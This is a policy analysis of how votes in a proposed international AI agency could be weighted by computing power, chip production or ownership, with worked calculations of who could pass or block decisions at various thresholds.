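# How Votes in an International AI Agency Would Divide by Computing Power, Chip Production and Investment

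## How a measure of AI capacity becomes votes and the power to block

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which governments would set rules for advanced AI, enforce them, or develop the technology together. Its designers would have to decide how members vote. Each state could have one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, or a veto, as in NATO. Alternatively, some states could have more votes than others, as in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where votes depend largely on the size of a member's economy.

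An agency that gives countries unequal votes needs a measure to base them on. For AI, this could be the computing power in a country's data centres, the AI chips its factories make, or the money invested in its AI companies. A capacity formula is a rule that turns such a measure into votes. How much power a country gets from 40% of the votes depends on how the other 60% is split and what percentage a decision needs to pass.

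### What the members would vote on

How a measure of AI capacity becomes votes and the power to block depends on the agency's job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt work on AI far beyond human ability until researchers can make it safe. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A governing council would decide on changes to these limits, inspections of suspicious sites and the budget.

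*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a very different agency, in which a group of governments would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can). Members would vote on which company builds it, what principles the model has to follow, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, the trained numbers that anyone could then copy and run.

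In both designs, much depends on what happens when a vote fails. If the council in the superintelligence treaty cannot agree on a change, the old limits stay. In an emergency, the agency's director can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so a member who wants the old limit back only has to withhold its consent. In Forethought's project, a failed vote on deployment keeps the model off the market. The power to block can therefore restrict AI or loosen limits on it, depending on which decision is blocked.

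The main reason to give some members more votes is that powerful states may otherwise not join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the International Seabed Authority as an example: its developing members apparently would not accept weighted votes, and the United States did not join. (The overview is a rough note, and its author took much of it from conversations with language models, so it is more useful as a survey of the subject than as a definitive source on any one organisation.) But weighted voting raises the risk that small states will lose every vote that matters to them, and compliance tends to be lower in bodies that use it.

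Of 266 international organisations in the decades after the Second World War, only around 20% used weighted votes, while around 45% used majority voting and 35% unanimity, according to the same overview. Weighted voting caught on mostly in development banks and commodity organisations, where the job was narrow and there was something obvious to count. Security organisations tend to use unanimity. An AI agency would resemble both kinds, because chips and dollars can be counted but decisions about who may train the most powerful models bear closely on national security. Governments might not accept a formula for those decisions just because the data exist.

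### From capacity to votes

The *International Cocoa Agreement 2026* (ICCO, 2026), the treaty behind the International Cocoa Organization, sets out step by step the type of formula an AI agency would need.

1. Choose an indicator. For cocoa it is the volume of trade: net exports for exporting members, imports for importing ones. For AI it could be computing power, chip production or investment.
2. Assign the indicator to countries. Cocoa counts where it crosses a customs border. AI is harder, because a data centre can stand in one country and belong to a company from another. Hosted compute (everything physically in the country) and owned compute (everything that the country's companies own, wherever it stands) can give quite different answers.
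3. Fix a date. The cocoa organisation takes the average of the last three years for which it has published data, and redoes the sum every year.
4. Convert the amounts into shares. Exporters split 1,000 votes in proportion to their exports, and importers split another 1,000, after adjustments that guarantee every member a handful of votes and stop any single country at 400.
5. Set a threshold. When the cocoa council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each of the two groups.

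Without the adjustments, the fourth step is a single division. If member *i* has capacity *c*ᵢ and the agency has *n* members, then

vote share of member *i* = 100% × *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

A member's share is its capacity divided by the total capacity of all members. A country outside the agency has no votes, and leaving its capacity out of the total raises each member's share.

If three members, A, B and C, have 400,000, 300,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents, their shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. If A then doubles its computing power in a year while the others stay the same, the new figures give it 800,000 out of 1.4 million, or 57.1%, and a majority by itself. With a three-year average like the one used for cocoa (two years at 400,000 and one at 800,000), A has only 47.1% and no majority. Averaging smooths out a bad cocoa harvest, but in an industry that grows as fast as AI it bases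 votes on outdated figures, which may be a flaw or may be exactly what the slower-growing members want. Either way, the third step deserves as much negotiation as the first.

The cocoa treaty also lets its council adopt a different statistical basis if the statistics cause trouble. That clause would be dangerous in an AI agency, because whoever chose the data would control how votes are divided.

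### Passing and blocking

A threshold is the percentage of votes that a decision needs. Four thresholds cover most of what weighted bodies do. Decisions in the World Bank's main lending arm normally take more than half of the votes. Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up to run communications satellites, came to use two-thirds for matters of substance. The World Bank arm requires 75% to increase its capital. The IMF requires 85% to amend its founding treaty or change its members' quotas, which are used to calculate their votes. The same fractions also appear in bodies where every state has one vote. For example, members of the World Trade Organization can adopt a binding interpretation of its agreements by a three-fourths majority, according to South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026).

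A member can pass a decision alone if its share of the votes reaches the threshold. It can block a decision alone if all the other members' votes together fall short of the threshold. Members that cannot block alone form a blocking minority if the votes left without them fall short of the threshold.

| Threshold | Share needed to pass alone | Share needed to block, alone or jointly |
| --- | --- | --- |
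| More than half | More than 50% | 50% or more |
| Two-thirds | 66.7% or more | More than 33.3% |
| 75% | 75% or more | More than 25% |
| 85% | 85% or more | More than 15% |

To block a decision that requires 85% of the votes, a member must hold more than 15%, because if it holds exactly 15%, the others have the 85% they need. The United States is the only country that can block such a decision alone at the IMF.

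The table lists the smallest groups among A, B and C that can pass a decision, first with the shares above and then with A still at 40% but the other 60% split 51 to 9.

| Shares of A, B and C | More than half | Two-thirds | 75% | 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | Any two members | A with B, or A with C | All three | All three |
| 40%, 51%, 9% | B alone | A with B | A with B | A with B |

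A member's voting power, meaning how often its vote decides the outcome, can differ greatly from its share of the votes. If A has 40%, B has 51% and decisions need more than half, B decides everything alone and A has no power. If B and C instead have 30% each and decisions need two-thirds, A is the only member with a veto. B and C cannot pass anything without A, while A needs only one of them and can choose whichever asks for less. At a 75% threshold, A loses this advantage because B and C also have vetoes.

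Real organisations have members in this range. In ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor, the European Union has about 45% of the votes and no other member has much more than 10%. Under a two-thirds rule, the EU could block a decision alone, but no other member could. However, ITER's members must agree unanimously on the budget, the admission of new members and changes to cost-sharing, so any member can block those decisions, whatever its share of the votes.

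These percentages are shares of all votes in the agency, whether or not they are cast. Many treaties count only votes cast, so an abstention makes a proposal easier to pass. For example, a cocoa exporter with the maximum of 400 votes out of 1,000 can block a proposal by voting no, because the other 600 votes fall short of two-thirds. If it abstains, only those 600 votes can count, and 400 of them are enough to pass the proposal.

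Some of these bodies, including the IMF's Executive Board and the WTO, look for consensus and rarely hold formal votes. The weights still matter, since governments presumably bargain with a fair idea of who would win a vote.

### Voting rules in published proposals

Forethought's project has the most detailed weights. Members vote according to their equity, or ownership stake, in the project. The United States gets 52% of the equity. The eight other founding members share 15%: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan is left out in the hope that China will join. Countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own get 10%, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% is for sale, in stages, to other governments and to companies, though companies get no votes.

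Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). The United States can block a major decision alone, and any four other founders can block one together. China could not block one alone, even if it bought all of the 23%.

The nine founders together have 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point above two-thirds. If they vote together, they can outvote the rest of the world combined. If the United States loses the support of even one of the other eight, which average just under 2% each, it probably has to find votes elsewhere to reach two-thirds.

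The figure of 52% is right only if every share of equity carries a vote. Forethought does not specify what happens to the votes on shares that companies buy, or on shares that nobody has bought yet. If those shares carry no votes, the total number of votes is smaller. The total also falls if countries that receive part of the 10% without joining have no vote. The table shows these effects, calculated from the percentages in the January 2026 proposal.

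| Equity that carries votes | Total | US share of votes | Thresholds at which the US passes alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | More than half |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | More than half, two-thirds |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | More than half, two-thirds, 75% |

With 67.5% of the vote, the United States would clear the two-thirds threshold by itself. Only the second condition, the consent of six founders, could then stop it from acting alone, and the draft treaty text in the proposal's appendix omits that condition. Under that text, the United States could release the model's weights or amend the treaty without any ally's support. This is surely an oversight, since Forethought presents the two-thirds rule as a real constraint on American power, but writing percentages into a treaty makes such oversights more likely. The proposal describes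 itself as a work in progress, and its 52% is a judgement about what Washington would accept, not the result of a formula.

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council without weighted votes. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only by consensus. Either member could veto the technical staff's decisions, so China would have the same power as the United States, whatever its share of the world's chips. More countries could join later, but the drafters want few of them, so that the agreement stays easy to change. In effect, this is a capacity rule with a single cut-off. The two states considered indispensable hold all the power, and others can join the debate if the council invites them.

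The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, sits at the other end. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The law professor Magliveras (2026) went through the text article by article, and his account contains no voting weights. The organisation's Council needs two-thirds of the members present and tries for consensus; failing that, two-thirds of the members present and voting decide. With 29 members, 20 make a quorum and 14 of those 20 can carry a decision if all of them vote. (Magliveras puts it at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is a little more than that.)

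By August the list had grown to 37 states, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China. If all of them take their seats, China will have one vote in 37, or 2.7%, the same as Lesotho, and blocking a decision in a full session will take 13 members. Votes are equal, but annual contributions follow the classes of the Universal Postal Union and may also reflect a member's level of development and capacity to pay. China may well have more influence than its vote share gives it, because it is the founder and host.

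Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation with two bodies modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and adds a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. The atomic agency gives its members equal votes and decides by majority, with two-thirds required for matters such as its finances. An AI agency that copied this system closely would therefore not need a formula for measuring capacity.

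The last of these designs has the data for a formula but no formula. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts, propose that countries other than the United States and China build frontier AI together. They want governance that is quick and doesn't wait for lengthy consensus, and they point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, for how members might contribute in proportion to their means. They set no voting rule. (CERN's members pay in proportion but vote as equals, so the precedent cuts both ways.)

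Forethought's project specifies voting weights, but it gives the eight smaller founders a combined share without splitting it by country. The superintelligence treaty, the Shanghai organisation and the Oxford blueprint don't specify weights. None of the four calculates national votes from a measure of AI capacity.

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues gives the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents as of October 2025, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries a combined 79,000. If only these countries were members and votes were proportional to computing power, the United States would have 77.7% of the votes, China 16.6% and the rest of the G7 5.7%. The United States could pass anything alone at the first three thresholds. At 85% it would need China, because the other members' votes would fall 1.6 points short without it. The blueprint also gives rounded shares of the whole world's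 computing power, with China at 15%. If every country joined and China had exactly 15% of the votes, it could not block anything by itself.

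## Votes by computing power located in each country

Hosted compute is probably the most natural basis for a capacity formula, because inspectors have to visit data centres where they are located, and a government can switch off any data centre on its territory, whoever owns it.

The best current estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the AI industry. In October 2026 it released the AI Chip Imports explorer, which estimates where the world's AI chips have ended up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. If votes matched these shares, the United States could pass decisions alone at two of the four thresholds (more than half and two-thirds), and China could not block any decision alone.

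These results change a lot with the unit, the date and the treatment of data centres that nobody has built yet.

### Following chips through customs

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they keep in each country, so Epoch has to infer it. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, Epoch traces the chips through Taiwan because nearly all advanced AI chips go through factories there for packaging, the step that mounts a finished processor beside its memory. Taiwan's exports therefore cover most of the supply.

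From there, many chips go to a second country, where a factory builds them into servers, and the servers may cross another border before anyone installs them. In outline, any estimate of this kind has to work out, for each country:

computing power kept = imports − exports of the same goods + domestic production that stays at home

The last term matters mainly for China. A chip that Huawei makes and sells in China leaves no customs record, so Epoch adds data on domestic production. The amount is still small, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

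The subtraction matters for nearly every other country. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data site OEC, adds up each country's chip and server imports for 2023 without subtracting anything. Hong Kong comes first with $66.9 billion, ahead of China with $53.4 billion. An agency that used these totals would rank Hong Kong as the world's leading AI power, although much of what enters its port goes on to the mainland and can be counted again there. OEC also takes the Netherlands' third place among server importers ($3.6 billion) as a sign of Europe's growing role in AI infrastructure. That may be right, but many goods bound for other countries also enter through the Netherlands.

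The result of subtracting a country's server exports also depends on whose trade records the agency uses. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with smuggling. The $3.2 billion of servers would count towards China's votes if the agency used China's records, but towards Malaysia's if it used Malaysia's.

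Importers can also have a financial reason to name one destination over another. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% duty on some advanced chips but exempted those for use in American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid hardly any of this duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of the year. Anyone importing these chips saves money by declaring that they will stay in the country. It is unclear whether this has inflated the American share, but governments would pay more attention to customs declarations if their votes depended on them.

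### The shares since 2022

The table applies Epoch's October 2026 estimates to an agency that every country has joined.

| Member | Share of computing power since 2022 | Can pass alone at | Can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | More than half, two-thirds | All four thresholds |
| China | About 10% | None | None |
| All other countries, if they vote together | About 18% | None | 85% |

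Epoch's summary gives percentages for only the first two countries. The remaining 18% covers Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and all other countries.

Older figures suggest how the 18 points might divide. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues lists 79,000 H100-equivalents for the six G7 countries other than the United States, about 7% of the American figure. If that ratio still holds, those six have about 5 of the 18 points, and the other 13 belong to places such as South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia, India and the Gulf. This is a guess that combines two datasets, and it is too rough to use for assigning votes.

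The countries outside the United States hold 28% of the votes, so some results are the same however the 18% held by countries other than China is divided. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, these countries can't block it even if they all vote no. If it needs 75%, they can block it only if China votes no along with others holding more than 15 of the 18 points. If it needs 85%, China can block it with a little over 5 points from the others, and the others can block it without China if nearly all of them vote no.

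Splitting the 18% into nine equal parts simplifies calculations that need individual members. The simplified agency has eleven members, with 72% of the votes for the United States, 10% for China and 2% for each of the nine others. If passing a decision takes 85% of the votes, China and any three of the nine can block it, since together they have 16%. At 75%, China needs eight of the nine to block. To pass a decision, the United States needs two small members at 75%, and either seven small members or China and two small members at 85%.

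The equal split among the nine countries is artificial. If one of them had 6%, it and China could block decisions that need 85% of the vote on their own, and the United States would have a strong reason to keep that country happy.

### The older count of clusters

Before the explorer, the usual source for national shares was Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, groups of AI chips that work together as one machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, found that about three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China, with only marginal amounts in the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan. Epoch's page for the dataset gives the same shares as of May 2025. The paper also warns that a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many are available over the internet.

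Both numbers fall right on a threshold. The United States could no longer pass 75% decisions alone if its share were a tenth of a point lower, and China could block decisions that require 85% if its share were a tenth of a point higher. The underlying data are much less precise than that.

The dataset's main problem is coverage, because it includes a cluster only when there is enough public information about it, and China publishes little. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the data through July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. A ranking built on the same dataset lists China at 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's later median estimate of smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which it puts at roughly a third of China's total. This implies a total of about 2 million by the end of 2025. Some of the difference is growth,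 but the dataset evidently missed most of what China had.

The cluster data nevertheless give China a larger share than the import data do, probably because they miss even more computing power outside China. In January 2026, the world's total was just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The blueprint's October 2025 figures for China and the whole G7 add up to 1.4 million, less than a tenth of that. American cloud companies presumably have many chips at sites that no press release describes. The import data also run into 2026, when the American share was rising.

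A better list of large sites would only partly solve this. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, using Epoch's figures, that in July 2026 more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, some still under construction, had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed computing power. Three of the top 60 are in China. Inspectors could verify 60 sites far more easily than they could verify a customs model, but a formula that counted only those sites would leave out almost three-quarters of the computing power.

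The import data include small sites, which makes them the better basis for national shares. However, they count a chip when it arrives, even if there is no building or electricity for it yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a companion database, has a similar limit because it records when chips are sold or shipped.

### Chips or computing power

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their combined computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's greater reliance on weaker chips and to export controls that limit what it can buy.

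If the agency gave votes by number of chips, China's 18% would be enough to block any decision that requires 85%. The American share would probably drop. The United States has 72 of the 90 percentage points of computing power outside China, or 80%. If every country outside China uses the same mix of chips, the United States also has 80% of their 82 points of chips, which is 65.6% of the total and just short of two-thirds. The mix surely differs between countries, so the true share could be above or below two-thirds. Counting chips instead of computing power may therefore leave the United States unable to pass major decisions alone.

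Counting all servers, including those not used for AI, would go further in the same direction. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the bank MUFG, shows 33.4 million installed servers in the United States, 21.2 million in China and a combined 12.2 million in the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India, France and Canada. The last row of the table assumes that only these eight countries are members.

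| What counts | United States | China | US can pass alone at | China can block alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | More than half, two-thirds | None |
| AI chips (2026 estimate; US share inferred) | About 66% | About 18% | More than half | 85% |
| Servers of all kinds (February 2026) | 50.0% | 31.7% | None | 75%, 85% |

In the last row, the United States has exactly half of the servers, to the decimal place the bank reports, which is not a majority. Its share would fall to 45% if votes were based on the number of operational data centres, of which it has 5,427, according to The Asset's *AI rewires trade*. With that share, it could block decisions at the three higher thresholds but could not pass any alone. Counting data centres would also give a small office server hall the same weight as a campus that trains frontier models.

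Computing power seems clearly a better unit than the number of chips if votes are meant to reflect who can build or run advanced AI. A formula based on chips would also give members a reason to buy cheap old ones for the votes. Chips can also be hard to count. The cluster dataset lists a planned French campus with 500,000 chips, and Epoch notes that it is unclear whether this means individual processors or packages that each contain two.

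But a formula based on computing power would give the United States some control over China's votes, because American export controls help determine which chips China can buy.

The H100-equivalent is only one possible unit of computing power. It rates a chip by how many operations it performs per second, but running AI models also depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips communicate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips evidently have a bigger advantage in running agents, so a unit based on that capacity would probably favour the United States, which has better access to those chips.

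### Installed and newly added computing power

何 reports from the explorer that the United States received 78% of the computing power added worldwide in the first half of 2026. If votes followed recent additions instead of the total since 2022, the United States could alone pass decisions that require 75% of the vote.

| Period | United States | All others | US can pass alone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
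| 2022 to 2026, all additions | 72% | 28% | More than half, two-thirds |
| First half of 2026 only | 78% | 22% | More than half, two-thirds, 75% |

The shares in the first row are moving towards those in the second. If the United States, with 72% of the total, keeps receiving 78% of what is added, its share will reach 75% when the total doubles, because equal amounts at 72% and 78% average 75%. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means that it doubles every seven months. Growth may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the 72% describes the situation in mid-2026, the United States would reach 75% in early 2027 at either pace. If negotiators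 chose a 75% threshold in 2026 to restrain the United States, it might no longer do so when the treaty took effect.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the United States' share at the end of 2025. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the first half of 2026 accounts for about 45% of all computing power added since 2022. If the United States received 78% of that and has 72% overall, it had only about 67% at the end of 2025. Epoch's earlier estimate for that date was about 75% of frontier computing power. The two estimates may define computing power differently. The higher one would let the United States alone pass a decision requiring 75% of the votes, while the lower one would put it barely above two-thirds.

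Recently added computing power would be a strange basis for votes in an agency meant to slow AI down. A country that stopped building data centres, as a treaty might require, would lose all its votes at the next recalculation, while a country that ignored the treaty would gain votes. Using the total added since 2022 would avoid this problem, but countries would keep votes for old chips that their owners may have switched off. Counting only chips in operation would be fairer, but it would require inspections, and the agency that would carry them out doesn't exist yet.

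### Sites that nobody has built yet

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, gives a very different distribution. It adds up 746 clusters from Epoch's dataset and puts the UAE second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, followed by Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. China is seventh with 400,000. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, repeats the figures as computing power that these countries hold today.

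The ranking's figures cannot be the computing power located in each country in January 2026. They add up to 79.3 million H100-equivalents for ten countries, more than five times the world total at that time. The UAE's figure alone is larger than that world total.

The explanation is in the individual entries of Epoch AI's dataset, which marks each cluster as existing or planned, a distinction the ranking omits. The largest entry in the UAE is the second phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with 20 million H100-equivalents due by 2030. Epoch describes this figure as a very rough estimate based on the site's power supply and completion date. An American entry of the same size, also for 2030, is a $200 billion campus that Meta was rumoured to be considering. Epoch rates the Abu Dhabi campus as likely and the Meta campus as unlikely, but the ranking counts both in full.

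The table compares the ranking's totals with the largest planned entries in the dataset as of 2025, and shows how votes based on those totals would be divided in an agency with these ten members.

| Country | H100-equivalents in the ranking | Of which large planned sites | Vote share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 39.7 million | 36.6 million | 50.0% |
| UAE | 23.1 million | 22.5 million | 29.1% |
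| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million | 9.1% |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | 6.4% |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 3.0% |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 1.5% |
| China | 0.4 million | None | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom, Finland and Germany | 0.2 million | None | 0.3% |

About 94% of the computing power in the ranking was planned but not yet built. Almost all of South Korea's figure comes from one 3-gigawatt project that its backers hoped to finish in 2028. Some of the planned sites have since opened, including Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now the world's largest AI data centre. Most of the total still depends on what is built around 2030.

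With these votes, the UAE and Saudi Arabia together have 38.2%, enough to block decisions that need a two-thirds majority. The UAE alone can block decisions that need 75% or 85%. China has practically no votes, although with the 2025 cluster shares it could almost block decisions at 85%. Its low share is little evidence of what China plans to build, since the Federal Reserve left China out of its own chart of planned clusters for lack of information. Counting planned clusters would reward governments for announcing them, and a government that built in secret would get no votes for a site until the agency found it.

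The American majority is also uncertain. With 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United States has 50.04% of the votes. Voronoi gives the same figure as about 39.6 million, which would lower the US share to 49.97%.

Whether to include the two giant campuses decides almost everything else.

| Sites counted | United States | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Thresholds at which the two Gulf states can block |
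| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in the ranking | 50.0% | 38.2% | Two-thirds, 75%, 85% |
| All except the rumoured Meta campus | 33.2% | 51.1% | All four |
| All except the Abu Dhabi campus | 66.9% | 17.4% | 85% |
| All except both | 50.1% | 26.2% | 75%, 85% |

A committee that assessed the prospects of two construction projects would in effect choose who runs the agency. Leaving out the site that Epoch considers unlikely, which seems reasonable, would give the two Gulf states a majority, and the United States would narrowly lose its ability to block decisions alone at a two-thirds threshold. If the agency instead left out only the Abu Dhabi campus, the United States could pass decisions alone at that threshold.

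The ranking also seems to count some sites twice, because later phases of a project in Epoch's dataset often include the earlier ones. For example, the second phase of a campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, is listed at 250 megawatts and the third at 400, because the third adds a 150-megawatt building to the second. The UAE's total of 6.4 gigawatts apparently includes both the 5-gigawatt campus and the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, which is part of it. Without the overlaps among the large planned sites, the two Gulf states drop to about 36%, which is still enough to block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. If the Meta campus is left out as well, they have just under half, which is no longer a majority.

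### What the Gulf has now

Without the large planned sites, the UAE has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia about 100,000. The ranking's chip counts imply similar amounts. It lists 188,000 chips for the UAE, which would provide about 470,000 H100-equivalents if each were as powerful as a recent Nvidia processor, or about 2.5 H100s in Epoch's data. To reach 23.1 million, each chip would have to be as powerful as 123 H100s. The figures don't match because the dataset includes the largest campuses' computing power but not their chip counts, since nobody has announced which chips they will use.

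Some of the remaining computing power may also have been planned. In 2025, for example, the Saudi company Humain announced a first phase of 18,000 Nvidia chips, a third of the 54,000 in Saudi Arabia's total.

The two Gulf states' remaining 600,000 H100-equivalents would together be about 4% of the world's total in January 2026. This is a rough estimate, because the dataset misses sites everywhere and the Gulf has kept building. According to the import data, all countries other than the United States and China have only about 18% combined. If decisions needed 85% of the vote, the Gulf would need more than 15% to block one alone. If it had that much, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and all of Europe would have to share less than 3%, which is hard to believe.

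Europe's position depends just as much on how the agency treats plans. The four European countries in the ranking have 3.3% of its computing power, nearly all of it in France. The largest French project is a 1-gigawatt campus planned for 2028, with about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Stargate UAE, planned for 2029, will have the same power supply, but Epoch estimates that it will have 2.5 million. For the Abu Dhabi campus in 2030, the estimate works out at 4 million per gigawatt. It makes sense to assume more computing power per gigawatt at later sites because chips keep getting more efficient, but a formula that uses these estimates gives countries more votes per gigawatt for sites with later completion dates.

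Counting gigawatts removes that advantage. Europe's share in the ranking nearly doubles to 6.3%, and the two Gulf states fall from 38.2% to 25.0%, which is right at the limit for blocking a vote that requires 75%. The Gulf's share is 2.9% if the count includes only chips that the dataset lists by number.

European announcements also need some discounting. The French company Sesterce plans two sites in eastern France with 500,000 processors by 2028 and more than a million by 2030. Epoch found that the 2028 figure doesn't fit the announced power supply, so it counts 300,000. Its dataset omits the 2030 expansion, though it includes Abu Dhabi's plans for that year.

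The ranking's more basic mistake is comparing one country's computing power in 2030 with another's in 2025. If the world's total only doubled each year, much more slowly than it has grown lately, it would rise from 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 to 240 million in January 2030. If the Gulf states had completed all their projects by then, their 30.3 million would be 12.6% of the total, too little to block a decision alone even if passing it required 85% of the votes. If the world's total kept growing at its recent pace, their share would be less than 2%.

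The planned data centres may well be late. The Saudi project at Neom, which accounts for most of the country's planned computing power, has a completion date of 2031, which Epoch calls a very rough guess. Epoch also warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

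## Computing power owned abroad, rented or smuggled

Some chips are located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. An agency could assign the votes for such a chip to any of the three countries. The choice makes no difference when Microsoft rents chips in Virginia to OpenAI, because the location, owner and user are all American.

American companies probably own about 80% of the world's AI computing power. If votes were divided by ownership, the United States could pass decisions alone, even those that need 75% of the vote. Chinese companies own just over 5%. Smuggled and rented chips raise China's share, but probably not above the 15% it must exceed to block decisions that need 85% of the vote.

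### One data centre under three rules

Suppose an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese AI developer. Its computing power counts for Malaysia under a host rule, for the United States under an owner rule, and for China under a user rule.

The table adds this data centre to the simplified agency, where Malaysia is one of the nine small members and has no other computing power.

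| Rule | United States | China | Malaysia | Small members the US needs to pass at 75% | Small members China needs to block at 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host | 72% | 10% | 2% | Two | Three |
| Owner | 74% | 10% | 0% | One | Three |
| User | 72% | 12% | 0% | Two | Two |

There is an argument for each rule. Malaysia can send inspectors and cut the power. The American company decides who may rent the chips, and the US government can give it orders. The Chinese developer decides what to train on them, which matters most to an agency that limits training runs. But a rental contract may last only a year, and if votes followed the renter, they would pass to the next customer's country when the contract ended. Votes based on a data center's location or owner would shift more slowly.

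American export controls already use all three tests. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. It also requires a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s.

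An agency could borrow these definitions, but it would still have to identify a chip owner's ultimate parent. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a case where that is hard. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

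Malaysia gets the votes for the servers on its territory under the host rule, and China gets them under the user rule. Under the owner rule, they go to Singapore if the agency goes by where Megaspeed is registered. But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. An agency that looked beyond the registration might decide that the owner was Chinese too.

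Even the location of some chips is in dispute. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025. American officials suspect that some went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said that it had identified substantially all of the chips.

### Votes by ownership

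The best figures on owned compute come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch divides chip makers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It attributes chips rented by an AI developer to the cloud company that owns them.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. Google had about 25%, the equivalent of 5 million H100s. Its chips alone would give the United States a veto over decisions that need 85% of the vote.

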